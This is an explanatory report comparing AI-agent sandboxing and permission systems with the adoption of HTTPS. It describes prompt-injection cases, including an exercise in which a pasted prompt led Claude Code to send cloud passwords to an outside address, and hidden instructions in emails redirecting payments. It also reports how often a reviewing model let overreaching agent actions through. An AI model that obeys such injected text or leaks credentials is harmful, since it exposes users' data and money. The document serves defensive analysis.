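A single command-line option turns all this off. Its full name begins with "dangerously" and its short name is "--yolo". The desktop app makes it slightly harder, because full access appears in the menu only after the user has enabled it in the settings, according to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions").

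Users who turn on Claude Code's sandbox can choose whether sandboxed commands run without prompts. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, just as Chrome used to fall back to HTTP when HTTPS failed. An employer can make Claude Code refuse to start instead. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can ask to rerun it outside, and users can permanently exempt particular programs from the sandbox.

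Copilot's sandbox is less disruptive because it blocks less. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* recommends starting with a default policy that lets the agent install packages, connect to a local development server and send finished work to GitHub. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* says the sandbox allows outgoing connections by default. Those settings would not stop a misled agent from sending a file to a stranger's server, unless the user had also restricted which files the agent could read.

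Support for Windows varies too. Codex has its own Windows sandbox. Copilot's needs a recent version of Windows 11, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*. Claude Code's sandbox works on Windows only inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem.

Some code editors have followed Codex in making the sandbox the default. Zed blocks its agent's commands from using the network or writing outside the project. Cursor runs commands automatically in a sandbox without network access. Its *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company chose this instead of very detailed allowlists.

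Defaults may matter less for sandboxes than they did for HTTPS on small websites. Site owners rarely had a reason to turn HTTPS off once their host had switched it on, but users have a reason to turn off a sandbox that keeps making their agent fail.

### Fewer prompts and less attention

When Anthropic introduced the sandbox in October 2025, it reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent. Anthropic's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of the announcement, specifies that this figure comes from internal use. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies counted different things, and both were measuring their own products. Anthropic's staff may also have set up their sandboxes better than a newcomer would.

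If a developer would otherwise see 100 prompts a day, an 84 per cent cut would leave 16 a day, or 80 in a working week. By comparison, Chrome's prompt for HTTP pages interrupted the median user less than once a week.

People seem to tire of agents' permission prompts as they do of browser warnings. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9 per cent. A better measure would be the share of dangerous requests that people approved.

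Experienced users let Claude Code act without asking about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. They have largely stopped checking each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. They have to notice the problem in time, which gets harder as agents write longer commands or work in teams.

Many users also write broad permission rules, such as one that lets the agent run any Python script, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Others use an option that skips every prompt. The article calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability, whereas skipping the prompts takes no maintenance. HTTPS spread once it had become the easy choice, but many users of coding agents still find it easier to work unsafely.

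Technical faults also give people a reason to turn the sandbox off. Cursor's sandbox scans the project's files before each command, and with some Docker setups the scan can hang, so even a trivial command never finishes. One suggested fix is to turn the sandbox off. None of this shows how many people work without protection.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a second AI model that reviews an agent's requests in place of the user. In Anthropic's tests, its reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It also let through about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic considers the reviewer a substantial improvement on skipping every prompt, but arguably worse than a person who reviews each action carefully.

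Even a careful reviewer cannot help if the user has been deceived. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like a routine task, but one step told Claude to send a file of cloud passwords to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a check on whether Claude was following the user's wishes would have found nothing wrong.

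Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have stopped this. Claude Code's default sandbox settings might not have been enough, because they let commands read password files. The unfamiliar address would normally have triggered a prompt, but the employee who had already trusted the email would have been the one answering it. A fixed allowlist that blocks all other addresses without prompting would have stopped the transfer.

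### Start-up time and other overhead

Sandboxes differ in how much they have to set up before a program can run. Claude Code's local sandbox needs little setup because it puts limits on ordinary programs. A container gives programs their own set of files but shares the computer's kernel. gVisor, software from Google, adds a layer that handles most of a container's requests, so fewer reach the computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine designed to start quickly.

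Anthropic uses several kinds of sandbox. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in gVisor containers, which have to start before the code can run. Claude Code's local sandbox adds little delay. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, has to boot a full virtual machine. Docker, which sells container software, runs each agent in a microVM and advertises that these microVMs start "in seconds".

These are companies' descriptions of their own products and not measured times, but a rough calculation shows when the delay would matter. Suppose a virtual machine takes five seconds to start and the agent then works for ten minutes:

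> 5 ÷ (5 + 600) ≈ 0.8%

TLS 1.2, by comparison, doubled the wait for the first byte of the bakery's page. A browser also needs a new connection for each site it visits, but an agent can use one sandbox for a whole session. A sandbox's start-up time is therefore a much smaller obstacle for long tasks than the handshake was for websites. It would matter more if each short command needed its own virtual machine.

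Reliability caused Anthropic more trouble. The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside its virtual machine, so users could not use Cowork if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and left only code execution inside it. Claude can now respond when the machine fails to start and help fix the fault, and the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the code can reach.

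The virtual machine also hid the agent from the security software that companies use to monitor their computers, much as HTTPS hid pages from the school's cache in Uganda. Anthropic lets administrators collect Cowork's activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Hosted sandboxes and who is billed

A provider can also run the agent on its own machines, just as Squarespace hosts its customers' websites. The user then doesn't have to install a sandbox or remember to turn it on, and the agent's commands cannot access files on the user's laptop.

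OpenAI's hosted version of Codex runs each task in a container. Claude Code on the web gives each session its own sandbox and keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside it. GitHub's hosted Copilot agent runs behind a firewall that, by default, limits internet access more tightly than Copilot's local sandbox does. Cloudflare offers hosted sandboxes to companies that build their own agents.

A local sandbox costs its user almost nothing extra because it runs on a computer they already have. Anthropic has open-sourced its sandbox software, and GitHub (2026) includes local sandboxes in the standard Copilot subscription.

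Hosted sandboxes usually come with a paid plan. Anthropic requires a Claude subscription for its hosted version. OpenAI includes hosted Codex tasks in ChatGPT plans. Business customers can buy credits for more use and get larger virtual machines that finish tasks faster. Developers who pay by the amount of text the model processes can run Codex on their own computers but do not get the hosted features.

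The user or their employer pays for a hosted sandbox, and a charity like Let's Encrypt would struggle to cover that cost. A certificate costs a fraction of a cent to issue, but a hosted sandbox uses memory and processor time for as long as the agent works, so its cost rises with use. Sponsors could more easily fund open-source sandbox software that runs on users' own computers.

Unlike the blogger, the person who pays for isolation gets much of the benefit. But developers may still choose less isolation than customers would want when an agent handles their records.

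Hosting also removes access that some tasks need. Code running on claude.ai cannot reach files on the user's computer, and its own files last only for the session. Anthropic says this setup poses minimal risk but limits what Claude can do. A hosted agent testing software against a database in a customer's office needs a connection to that database, and the provider cannot safely open such connections for every customer by default.

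### Installing a package and running the tests

Suppose the bakery's web developer asks an agent to choose and install a package for calculating delivery dates, use it in the order form, run the tests and save the result in the project's version history. Some of the tests connect to a copy of the website already running on the developer's computer. The table compares Codex at its default settings with Claude Code when its sandbox is on and sandboxed commands run without prompts.

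| Step | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project's files | Runs freely | Runs freely |
| Download the package | Needs a prompt | Needs a prompt for each new host |
| Edit the order form | Runs freely | Needs a prompt, unless the user has chosen to accept edits |
| Run tests that need only the project's files | Runs freely | Runs freely |
| Run tests that connect to the local website | Blocked unless the user approves more access | Blocked unless the user changes a setting or runs the tests outside the sandbox |
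| Save to the version history | Needs a prompt | Runs freely |

In Claude Code, the developer can avoid some of these prompts in later sessions by choosing "don't ask again" for the package registry, which adds it to the allowlist. If the installer stores downloaded files in a folder outside the project, it may still fail until the developer permits that folder too. Copilot's default policy would allow both the download and the connection to the local website, but it would also leave the internet open to the agent.

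Other tools fail in Claude Code's sandbox for less obvious reasons. Jest, a popular program for running JavaScript tests, can hang because its helper program, Watchman, does not work there. Docker doesn't work there either. Most database software ignores the proxy, so it cannot connect even to a host on the allowlist. On macOS, some command-line tools cannot verify HTTPS certificates. Anthropic's documentation lists these problems and suggests running several of the tools outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access. The list shows that the sandbox can interfere with ordinary development work, but not how often it makes a task fail.

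Engineers can fix some of these problems without weakening the protection. Jest works if the agent runs it without Watchman, and a better proxy could support more database software. These problems are like the slow handshakes and confusing configuration files of early HTTPS. But engineers can't fix the conflict between blocking unfamiliar addresses and letting an agent download from them.

Hosted Codex partly gets around this with a setup phase that has network access and installs the packages the developer has listed. Codex then removes any passwords or keys that the setup needed, and the agent works offline by default. This suits projects whose requirements are known in advance. In the bakery's case, the agent is supposed to choose the package, so the developer would have to choose it first or give the agent network access during the task.

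Codex can also search the web without giving the agent's commands network access. By default, it searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces the risk of prompt injection, but OpenAI still tells users not to trust the results, because indexed pages can also contain malicious instructions.

OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox. According to OpenAI, the network rules allow the hosts that staff are expected to need, block some others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Somebody who knows the company's work had to decide which hosts to allow and which to block.

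Hosting companies could switch on HTTPS without knowing what a site was for, but whoever sets a sandbox's default has to guess what the agent will need. Cutting off the network doesn't affect an agent correcting spelling mistakes in a bakery's order form, but it stops one asked to install a package.

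## Issuing permissions to AI agents automatically

Nobody would have to guess an agent's needs in advance if software could work them out for each task and issue matching permissions, much as a CA issues certificates through ACME. The software would have to establish which agent is asking, give it a credential that other services accept, and decide what its task requires. Engineers have automated much of the credential work with methods close to ACME's. Deciding what a task requires is harder, and agents restricted by automatically written rules often fail to finish their work.

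### Proving which program is asking

Companies needed a way for programs to identify themselves to each other long before they used AI agents. SPIFFE is an open standard for this, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Suppose the bakery has grown into a chain and runs an ordering agent on a server rented from Amazon. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a process that would go roughly like this:

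1. An administrator registers the agent with the company's SPIRE server, which acts as a private CA. The entry pairs a name for the agent with properties it must have, such as the user account it runs under and the location of its program file.
2. A helper program on the rented machine gets an identity document from Amazon and sends it to the SPIRE server, which checks with Amazon that it is genuine.
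3. The helper sends signing requests for the programs registered to that machine, and the SPIRE server signs their certificates.
4. The ordering agent asks the helper for its certificate. The helper finds out from the operating system which program is calling and what properties it has.
5. If the properties match the entry, the helper hands over the certificate and its private key.

Steps 2 to 5 resemble ACME. In both, a program proves something that another program can check, and a CA signs a certificate without human involvement. The agent doesn't need a stored password that somebody could steal. The certificates also expire much sooner than a website's. They last one hour by default, according to the *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts both projects, while Let's Encrypt's shortest certificates last six days.

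Step 1 has no equivalent in ACME, because DNS already records where each domain points. In SPIRE, somebody has to describe each program first. That is manageable for an ordering agent that runs all year, but the entry identifies the program, not its current task, so the agent has the same certificate whether it is comparing flour prices or paying a bill. It also keeps that certificate if a prompt injection misleads it, because its user account and program file have not changed.

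### How an agent gets access to another company's service

SPIRE works best where one organisation runs all the machines, but agents often need services that belong to someone else. Many agents connect to these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give agents tools and data. MCP's optional authorization rules use OAuth, the system behind web pages that ask whether an app may access your account.

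Suppose the baker's agent needs to read invoices held by an online accounting service. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July 2026 version, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The agent's software, called the client, sends a request without a credential. The accounting service refuses it and names the permission required, called a scope, such as "invoices:read".
2. The client looks up which authorization server issues credentials for the accounting service.
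3. The client identifies itself with an HTTPS address. The authorization server fetches a file from that address and checks that it lists the place where the client wants to receive its reply.
4. The client opens a page in the baker's browser, and she agrees to the request.
5. The authorization server sends a one-time code back through the browser. The client exchanges the code for an access token, and proves that it started the request by revealing a secret whose fingerprint it sent in step 4.
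6. The client attaches the token to every request. The accounting service checks that the token is valid and was issued for this service.

Step 3 is the closest to ACME's HTTP challenge, because the server gets information about an applicant by fetching a file from an address the applicant has named. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) proposed this method for MCP. It lets a client use an authorization server without anybody registering it there first. The secret in step 5 does a similar job to the account key's fingerprint in ACME, since a thief who copies the code cannot use it without the secret.

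The tokens are also short-lived, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software. But anyone who obtains a token can usually use it until it expires. SPIFFE therefore recommends certificates over tokens, since using a certificate also requires its private key. MCP limits the damage by making each token valid for only one service.

Step 4 still needs a person, but employers can make some of these decisions for their staff. The November 2025 version of MCP added a feature called Cross App Access. With it, an employer could approve the accounting service once for all its staff, much as a hosting company turns on HTTPS for all its customers. Auth0 (2026), another login company, describes this as moving authorization from the individual to the organisation. Parecki (2025) explains in *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* that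 he and others wanted the rules to work for large companies as well as hobbyists.

Permissions also tend to accumulate. If the agent later needs to change an invoice, the accounting service rejects the request and identifies the missing scope. The client then requests the new scope along with its existing ones, to keep access it still needs. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as a way to support long tasks when the permissions they require become clear only during the work. But an agent that has finished reading invoices can also keep permission to read them while it does something else.

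### Certificates designed for agents

Several groups proposed new kinds of certificate in 2026. *Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Device Attestation Extension* (Rajala, Bonnell and Hurst, 2026) adds an ACME challenge in which a device proves its identity with a signed statement about itself. This draft is further along than the others because it comes from the IETF's ACME working group, but it identifies the hardware, not the agent running on it. *Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Identity-Controlled Validation Extension* (Geng, Wu and Chen, 2026) proposes a challenge for proving control of an identity instead of a domain. A third draft, which AgentLair (2026) describes on its blog, ties each agent to a domain checked through ACME and gives each version of the agent its own certificates.

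The proposals differ on whether a certificate should include permissions. *AI Agent Identity Certificate (AIC) Extension for X.509 v3* (Wei, 2026) links an agent to the person responsible for it and deliberately leaves permissions to other systems. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) puts the agent's capabilities in the certificate, with limits on what it may delegate. Wei's approach seems more practical because the person responsible for an agent rarely changes, while the permissions it needs can change with every task. A certificate that listed permissions would have to be replaced each time or grant more than the task needs.

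### Why existing permissions are too broad

Even if nobody had to click "agree", an ordinary OAuth scope would give most agents more access than they need. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can check whether the scope allows transfers, but the scope doesn't specify the amount or recipient, so a misled agent could send any sum to anybody. Finer scopes, such as "transfer up to $500", don't solve this, because each combination of amount and recipient would need its own scope, and some amounts are unknown until the agent has looked something up.

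Software development has the same problem. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that one common type of GitHub token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can access. A read-only token for one project would have prevented the attack the paper describes, but it would not have let the agent do the user's next task, fixing a failing build, which requires changing code.

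*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to base permissions on an agent's current task instead of its lasting identity. This follows the old principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the access its job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that companies usually give employees permissions by role because nobody could set them anew for each task. But an agent receives its task as text, so software can read it and determine the permissions before work starts.

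### CaMeL and Progent

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 to stop prompt injections from changing what an agent does. It uses two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The other extracts information from emails and web pages but cannot give the planning model instructions. An injected sentence such as "forward the inbox to this address" therefore cannot add a step to the program.

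Malicious text can still change the information that the program uses, for instance by supplying a false account number. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of information with its source and with who may see it, and checks the labels before each action. A sandbox has no such labels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows email, a misled agent can send private data in a plausible message.

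CaMeL still requires some manual work. For the tests in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), the researchers themselves wrote CaMeL's rules for each action and marked which parts of each tool's output to trust.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write an agent's permission rules and revise them as the agent works. Each rule allows or forbids a tool with particular inputs. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The list turns out to include posting a summary to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes rules that also allow reading recent emails and posting to Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name.

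The model writing these revisions reads untrusted text, so an attacker could mislead it too. Progent therefore uses a separate logic program to compare the old and new rules. If *A(P)* is the set of actions that the rules *P* allow, Progent adopts the new rules *P′* automatically only when

> *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

New rules can take effect without approval only if they allow nothing that the old ones forbade. A prompt injection in an email from one of Alice's colleagues might cause the model to propose sending the inbox to a stranger, but the agent can't do so unless somebody approves the wider rules.

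Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, workplace chat, travel and office tasks in which attackers' instructions are hidden in the data the agent reads. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent still completed almost as many tasks. The researchers automatically approved every request for wider rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded.

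Only 6 per cent of revisions needed approval. If approvals were spread evenly, a task with ten revisions would have a 46 per cent chance of needing at least one:

> 1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%

Someone who delegated 20 such tasks a day would get about 12 requests. That is far fewer than if they had to approve every action, but enough for them to stop reading the requests carefully.

### How many tasks the agents still finish

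Those early scores came mostly from attacks with fixed wording. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, used attacks that a program revised according to whether earlier versions had worked. They compared several defences on 57 AgentDojo tasks, including CaMeL, Progent and two others called DRIFT and ROPE. DRIFT plans a sequence of actions from the request and checks the agent against it, and ROPE checks where sensitive information came from. The table shows results for two models, with the undefended figures added up from the paper's results for each group of tasks:

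| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 52.4% | 77% | 8.7% |
| Progent | 63% | 7.7% | 74% | 1.5% |
| ROPE | 60% | 4.4% | 67% | 1.8% |
| DRIFT | 49% | 6.4% | 51% | 1.0% |
| CaMeL | 26% | 0.0% | 53% | 1.8% |

No attack was under way during these tasks, so the defences themselves caused the losses. CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini, but it also kept the model from completing more than half of the tasks it could otherwise do. Progent did best on this measure, though each task counts for almost two percentage points, so its lead over ROPE with GPT-4o-mini is two tasks.

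Progent's advantage disappeared on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks in software development, shopping and daily life. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7 per cent of them without a defence and 6.7 per cent with Progent. An agent often learns what such a task involves only by reading outside material, so it is hard to derive rules from the request that allow the right actions.

Progent also did badly when agents worked by typing commands, as coding agents do. In *INFUSE* (2026), it reduced the number of useful results by 64 to 75 per cent on three of four models, with no clear improvement in security. *INFUSE* tested its own adaptation of Progent, so another version might do better. Rules about a tool's inputs are probably easier to write for a "send money" tool, which takes a recipient and an amount, than for a tool that can run any command.

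Newer models resist many attacks by themselves, which makes the loss of completed tasks harder to justify. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 without a defence, the *AutoDojo* attacks succeeded only 1.8 per cent of the time. CaMeL reduced this to 0.5 per cent, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 70 to 40 per cent. That could be worthwhile for an agent that controls a company's bank account, where one successful attack might be very expensive, but few people would accept it for an agent that books restaurants.

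### ROPE: different sources for different tasks

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) offers probably the best compromise so far between security and getting work done. It lets the agent read anything and act in any order. It checks only actions that change something or send data out, such as a payment, and within those actions, only the inputs that an attacker could exploit, such as the recipient.

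Someone first lists these sensitive inputs for each tool, with a default rule about where each may come from. This happens once for each set of tools. When a task arrives, a language model reads the request and adjusts the rules before the agent has seen any outside text. A value can come from three kinds of trusted source:

- the user's own request and account details
- a source that the user named, if its identity can be verified, such as an authenticated email address
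- protected records, such as the bank's log of past payments

Before each sensitive action, an ordinary program checks that the value appears in one of the sources allowed for that task. Rewording an injection does not help the attacker, because the program checks only where the value came from. This protection depends on correct rules and working email authentication. It does not cover attacks that mislead the user through the agent's written reply.

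On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, agents using ROPE completed 36.7 per cent of tasks, and attacks on them succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time. Agents using DRIFT completed 18.3 per cent. In the later *AutoDojo* tests, ROPE agents completed 43.3 per cent of tasks, and 2.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. Several researchers worked on both papers, so they were partly judging their own system. Even at the higher completion rate, ROPE agents did not finish about one in 14 of the tasks that an undefended agent could finish.

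A stricter approach suits small models, which are bad at writing rules. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the models wrote the rules for Progent, attacks got through on 14 of them. CapLite derives its rules from the descriptions of the tools, and allows a change only if the user's request states every detail that determines whom or what the change affects. None of 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded, but agents completed only 29.0 per cent of tasks under attack, slightly more than the 27.2 per cent with CaMeL.

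### Paying an invoice from an email

Suppose the baker tells her agent, "Pay the invoice that Hilltop Mill emailed me today." The email contains a bill for $640 and an account number. Another email in her inbox contains a hidden instruction for the agent to pay a different account.

| Decision | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Which emails may the agent use? | The request: today's messages from Hilltop Mill |
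| What may it change? | The request: it may make one payment, but not forward emails or change a password |
| Which account should it pay? | The invoice, which is untrusted, checked against past payments to the mill |
| How much should it pay? | The invoice; past bills can show that the amount is unusual, but not that it is wrong |
| What if the mill has a new account number? | The baker, preferably after she phones the mill |
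| Did the flour arrive? | The baker, unless another trusted record shows it |

The first two limits are the easiest to automate. CaMeL's planning model could write a program that finds the invoice, extracts the account number and amount, and makes one payment, so the hidden text could not add a second. But the account number and amount would still come from an email, so a rule requiring a trusted source for them would block the payment.

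Progent might first allow only the email search and then, once the agent has read the invoice, ask for approval to make a payment. CapLite would refuse the payment because the baker's request does not state the account or the amount. The baker could type them in herself, but then the agent would save her very little work.

ROPE could let the payment through if the account number appears in an authenticated email from the mill. The hidden text would fail this check because it came from somebody else. But authentication shows only who sent the message, just as a certificate shows only who controls a domain. A criminal who has broken into the mill's email account could send an invoice with his own account number, and it would pass the check. A stricter rule would accept only accounts that the bakery has paid before, which would stop the criminal but also block the first payment to any new supplier.

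The model that sets ROPE's rules has to choose between these options using only the baker's one-sentence request. She knows whether she is expecting a bill from the mill, but she didn't mention it.

### A fact or a judgement

The main objection to issuing permissions like certificates is that deciding what a task needs is partly a matter of judgement. Control of a domain is a fact, so a CA can set a test that only somebody in control of the domain should be able to pass. No such test can show that an agent needs to pay $640, because that depends on what the user meant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a request may be ambiguous, or that software may derive broader permissions from it than the user intended.

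Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem. OAuth grants too much even when a request is clear, and software can correct that without guessing. In their system, PAuth, the user signs the text of the task, and each service works out which actions to expect. If the baker asks to pay a quarter of her credit card balance from her bank account, the bank expects one payment to the card company for that amount. The card company signs the balance, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $1,200, the bank accepts a payment of $300 but asks the baker about one of $301.

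PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in its tests and stopped all 634 altered actions. For requests like these, a permission is almost as easy to check as control of a domain, although a language model at each service has to translate the request correctly. Each service also receives the full text of the task, which some users may not want.

Many requests are less precise. When a value has to come from a file or an email, PAuth asks the user to confirm it. The *AutoDojo* paper classifies 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo by how much the request leaves open. Of the 13 that involve changing something, such as making a payment or updating an address, only one states all the details. The other 12 are requests such as "Please pay the bill, like last month." These are researchers' examples and not a sample of what people ask their agents to do, but people delegate in large part so that they can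 leave out such details.

Agents could still get many of their permissions from standard sets written for common tasks. The set for paying a bill could let an agent read one invoice and make one payment, up to a fixed amount, to an account the user has paid before. The agent would need to ask a person only when a bill fell outside those limits. A bank could write such a set once for all its customers, and ROPE's list of sensitive inputs already works similarly. This approach is closer to how HTTPS spread than having a language model write new rules for every task, because experts could inspect the set and millions of people could use it.

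A standard set would turn the judgement into something a program can check, but somebody would still have to choose the limits. A limit of $1,000 might suit the baker but be too low for a builder who buys timber. The set would also have to cover enough of what people ask for. Progent's results on AgentDyn show that rules suited to routine tasks can be unsuitable for open-ended ones. None of these studies measured how many everyday tasks would fit a standard set, or how often people would have to make exceptions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Without those figures, a bank could not tell whether its limits would protect customers from fraud or mainly get them used to approving every exception.

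## Who could press for isolated agents as browsers pressed for HTTPS

Developers will not adopt standard permissions for agents unless they have a reason to. Browser makers could give website owners a reason to adopt HTTPS because a browser can detect which sites lack it and warn nearly everyone who visits them. No organisation can do both for AI agents in general. Employers come closest, but only on the computers they manage.

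Outsiders can't easily tell whether an agent is isolated. Suppose the baker's agent orders flour on Hilltop Mill's website. The mill's server receives the same request whether the agent runs in a locked-down virtual machine or on a laptop where it can read the bakery's bank passwords. The mill could hide a test instruction in its page, telling the agent to send a file to some address. But if no file arrived, the mill wouldn't know whether the sandbox had blocked the transfer or the model had not followed the instruction.

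The organisations that deal with agents each see something different:

| Who | What they can observe | What they can withhold | Whom refusal would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system makers | Whether a program runs in a container, and under which rules | Files, network access and other programs | Developers whose tools don't fit the required format |
| Employers | Which agents run on staff computers | Company files and services | Staff who rely on unapproved agents |
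| Browser makers | What a built-in agent opens and types | Pages and saved logins | Users of that agent |
| Tool registries and app stores | The package a developer submits | A listing | Small developers |
| Model companies | The text an agent sends to the model | The model | All of the agent's users |
| Websites | Who signed a request | Pages and purchases | People whose agents don't sign |
| Insurers | Customers' answers, and claims after an incident | Cover, or a lower price | Small firms with few records |
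| Standards bodies and regulators | What companies report or inspectors find | Approval, where a law requires it | Companies that can't afford to comply |

### Microsoft's rules for Windows

An operating system handles every program's requests for files, so it can enforce a sandbox as well as detect one. Windows keeps a registry on each computer of MCP servers, the programs that give agents their tools. Under Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), the registry by default shows agents only servers that come in a signed package, declare what they need and can run in containment. Developers can relax these checks for testing.

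The condition already excludes some tools. Many developers distribute MCP servers as bundles, a format whose specification Anthropic hosts on GitHub. According to Microsoft's documentation, bundles cannot run in containment, so the registry leaves them out by default. To get a server in, a developer has to supply it as an .exe file and register it through Microsoft's own package format. That is routine for a large software company but a nuisance for someone giving away a short script.

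A contained server can still leak the user's files. It runs under a separate user account, so it cannot see the user's passwords or the windows they have open, and it needs permission to read their files. But Microsoft lets it connect to the internet, and permission to read files, once given to one server, covers every server that the same app uses. Suppose the baker lets a spreadsheet tool read her Documents folder. A weather tool in the same app can then read that folder too and send its contents anywhere, even though both tools count as contained.

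Microsoft has since built a stricter system, Execution Containers, which *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced in June. A developer lists the files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a company post about the finished version, gives the example of an agent updating a website. The agent may edit the site's files and read the live server's settings, but it cannot change those settings, even if the model selects that as the quickest way to finish.

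Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that the containers became generally available in October. GitHub's command-line agent was already using them in June, and Microsoft's partners include OpenAI and Nvidia. Developers choose whether to use the containers, unless an employer requires it. Agents on Macs or rented Linux servers are outside Microsoft's reach.

### Employers

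On 17 November 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of a policy in Intune, the service companies use to manage staff computers. An employer lists the agents it does not allow. If a Windows computer runs one of them, the employer can cut that computer off from company files and services until the employee removes the agent. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) reports that administrators can find 60 types of agent this way, including Claude Code and Codex.

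This policy checks only which agent is present, so an approved agent with its sandbox switched off would pass. Microsoft is also introducing policies that let employers set file and network limits for agents that support Execution Containers. A company can block hosted agents from its systems unless they run on cloud computers that meet its security requirements, according to *Windows 365 for Agents*.

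Employers could require isolated agents, as the White House required federal agencies to use HTTPS, because they too have authority over everyone the rule would cover and can check who has complied. They also have a motive, because a misled agent could leak their records. But an employer's policy would not cover a freelancer's laptop or a three-person bakery with no IT department.

Large buyers could extend the pressure to their suppliers by requiring them to isolate their agents, as Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS. Insurers could charge lower premiums to customers who isolate theirs. Unless they paid for inspections, buyers and insurers would have to rely mostly on what suppliers and customers told them.

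### Browser makers and model companies

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. Five, including Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, work mainly by operating a browser or a whole computer. A browser with a built-in agent can monitor every page the agent opens, and could keep it away from a bank's website. However, Chrome's warnings were about other people's websites, while Perplexity and OpenAI each make both the browser and the agent, so a warning would discourage people from using the company's own product. A browser also can't inspect the sandbox around an agent that runs outside it.

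Nearly all 30 agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could press for isolation by refusing to serve any agent that has no sandbox. But they might not be able to tell whether an agent has one. They receive the commands that the model proposes and the results that the agent's software sends back, but those results can look the same with or without a sandbox, and the software could misreport them. If all three companies refused a developer, it could switch to an open-weight model.

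### Signed requests to websites

Automated programs traditionally identified themselves to websites by putting a name in each request, which anyone could copy. Web Bot Auth replaces the name with a signature:

1. The agent's operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own domain.
2. The agent signs each request. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) requires the signature to cover the website's name or the full address, the times of signing and expiry, an identifier for the key, and a tag that marks the purpose.
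3. The website, or a CDN in front of it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

As in ACME, the proof depends on control of a domain. In an example from Castle, a security company, OpenAI's agent identifies itself through chatgpt.com with a signature that expires after an hour. The signature covers the name of the site the agent is visiting, so someone who copies the request cannot use it on another site.

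*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is a newer version, drafted for an IETF working group. Companies began using the signatures before the standard was final. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation describes using them to verify agents, and the blog post *web-bot-auth* lists Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel as checking them too.

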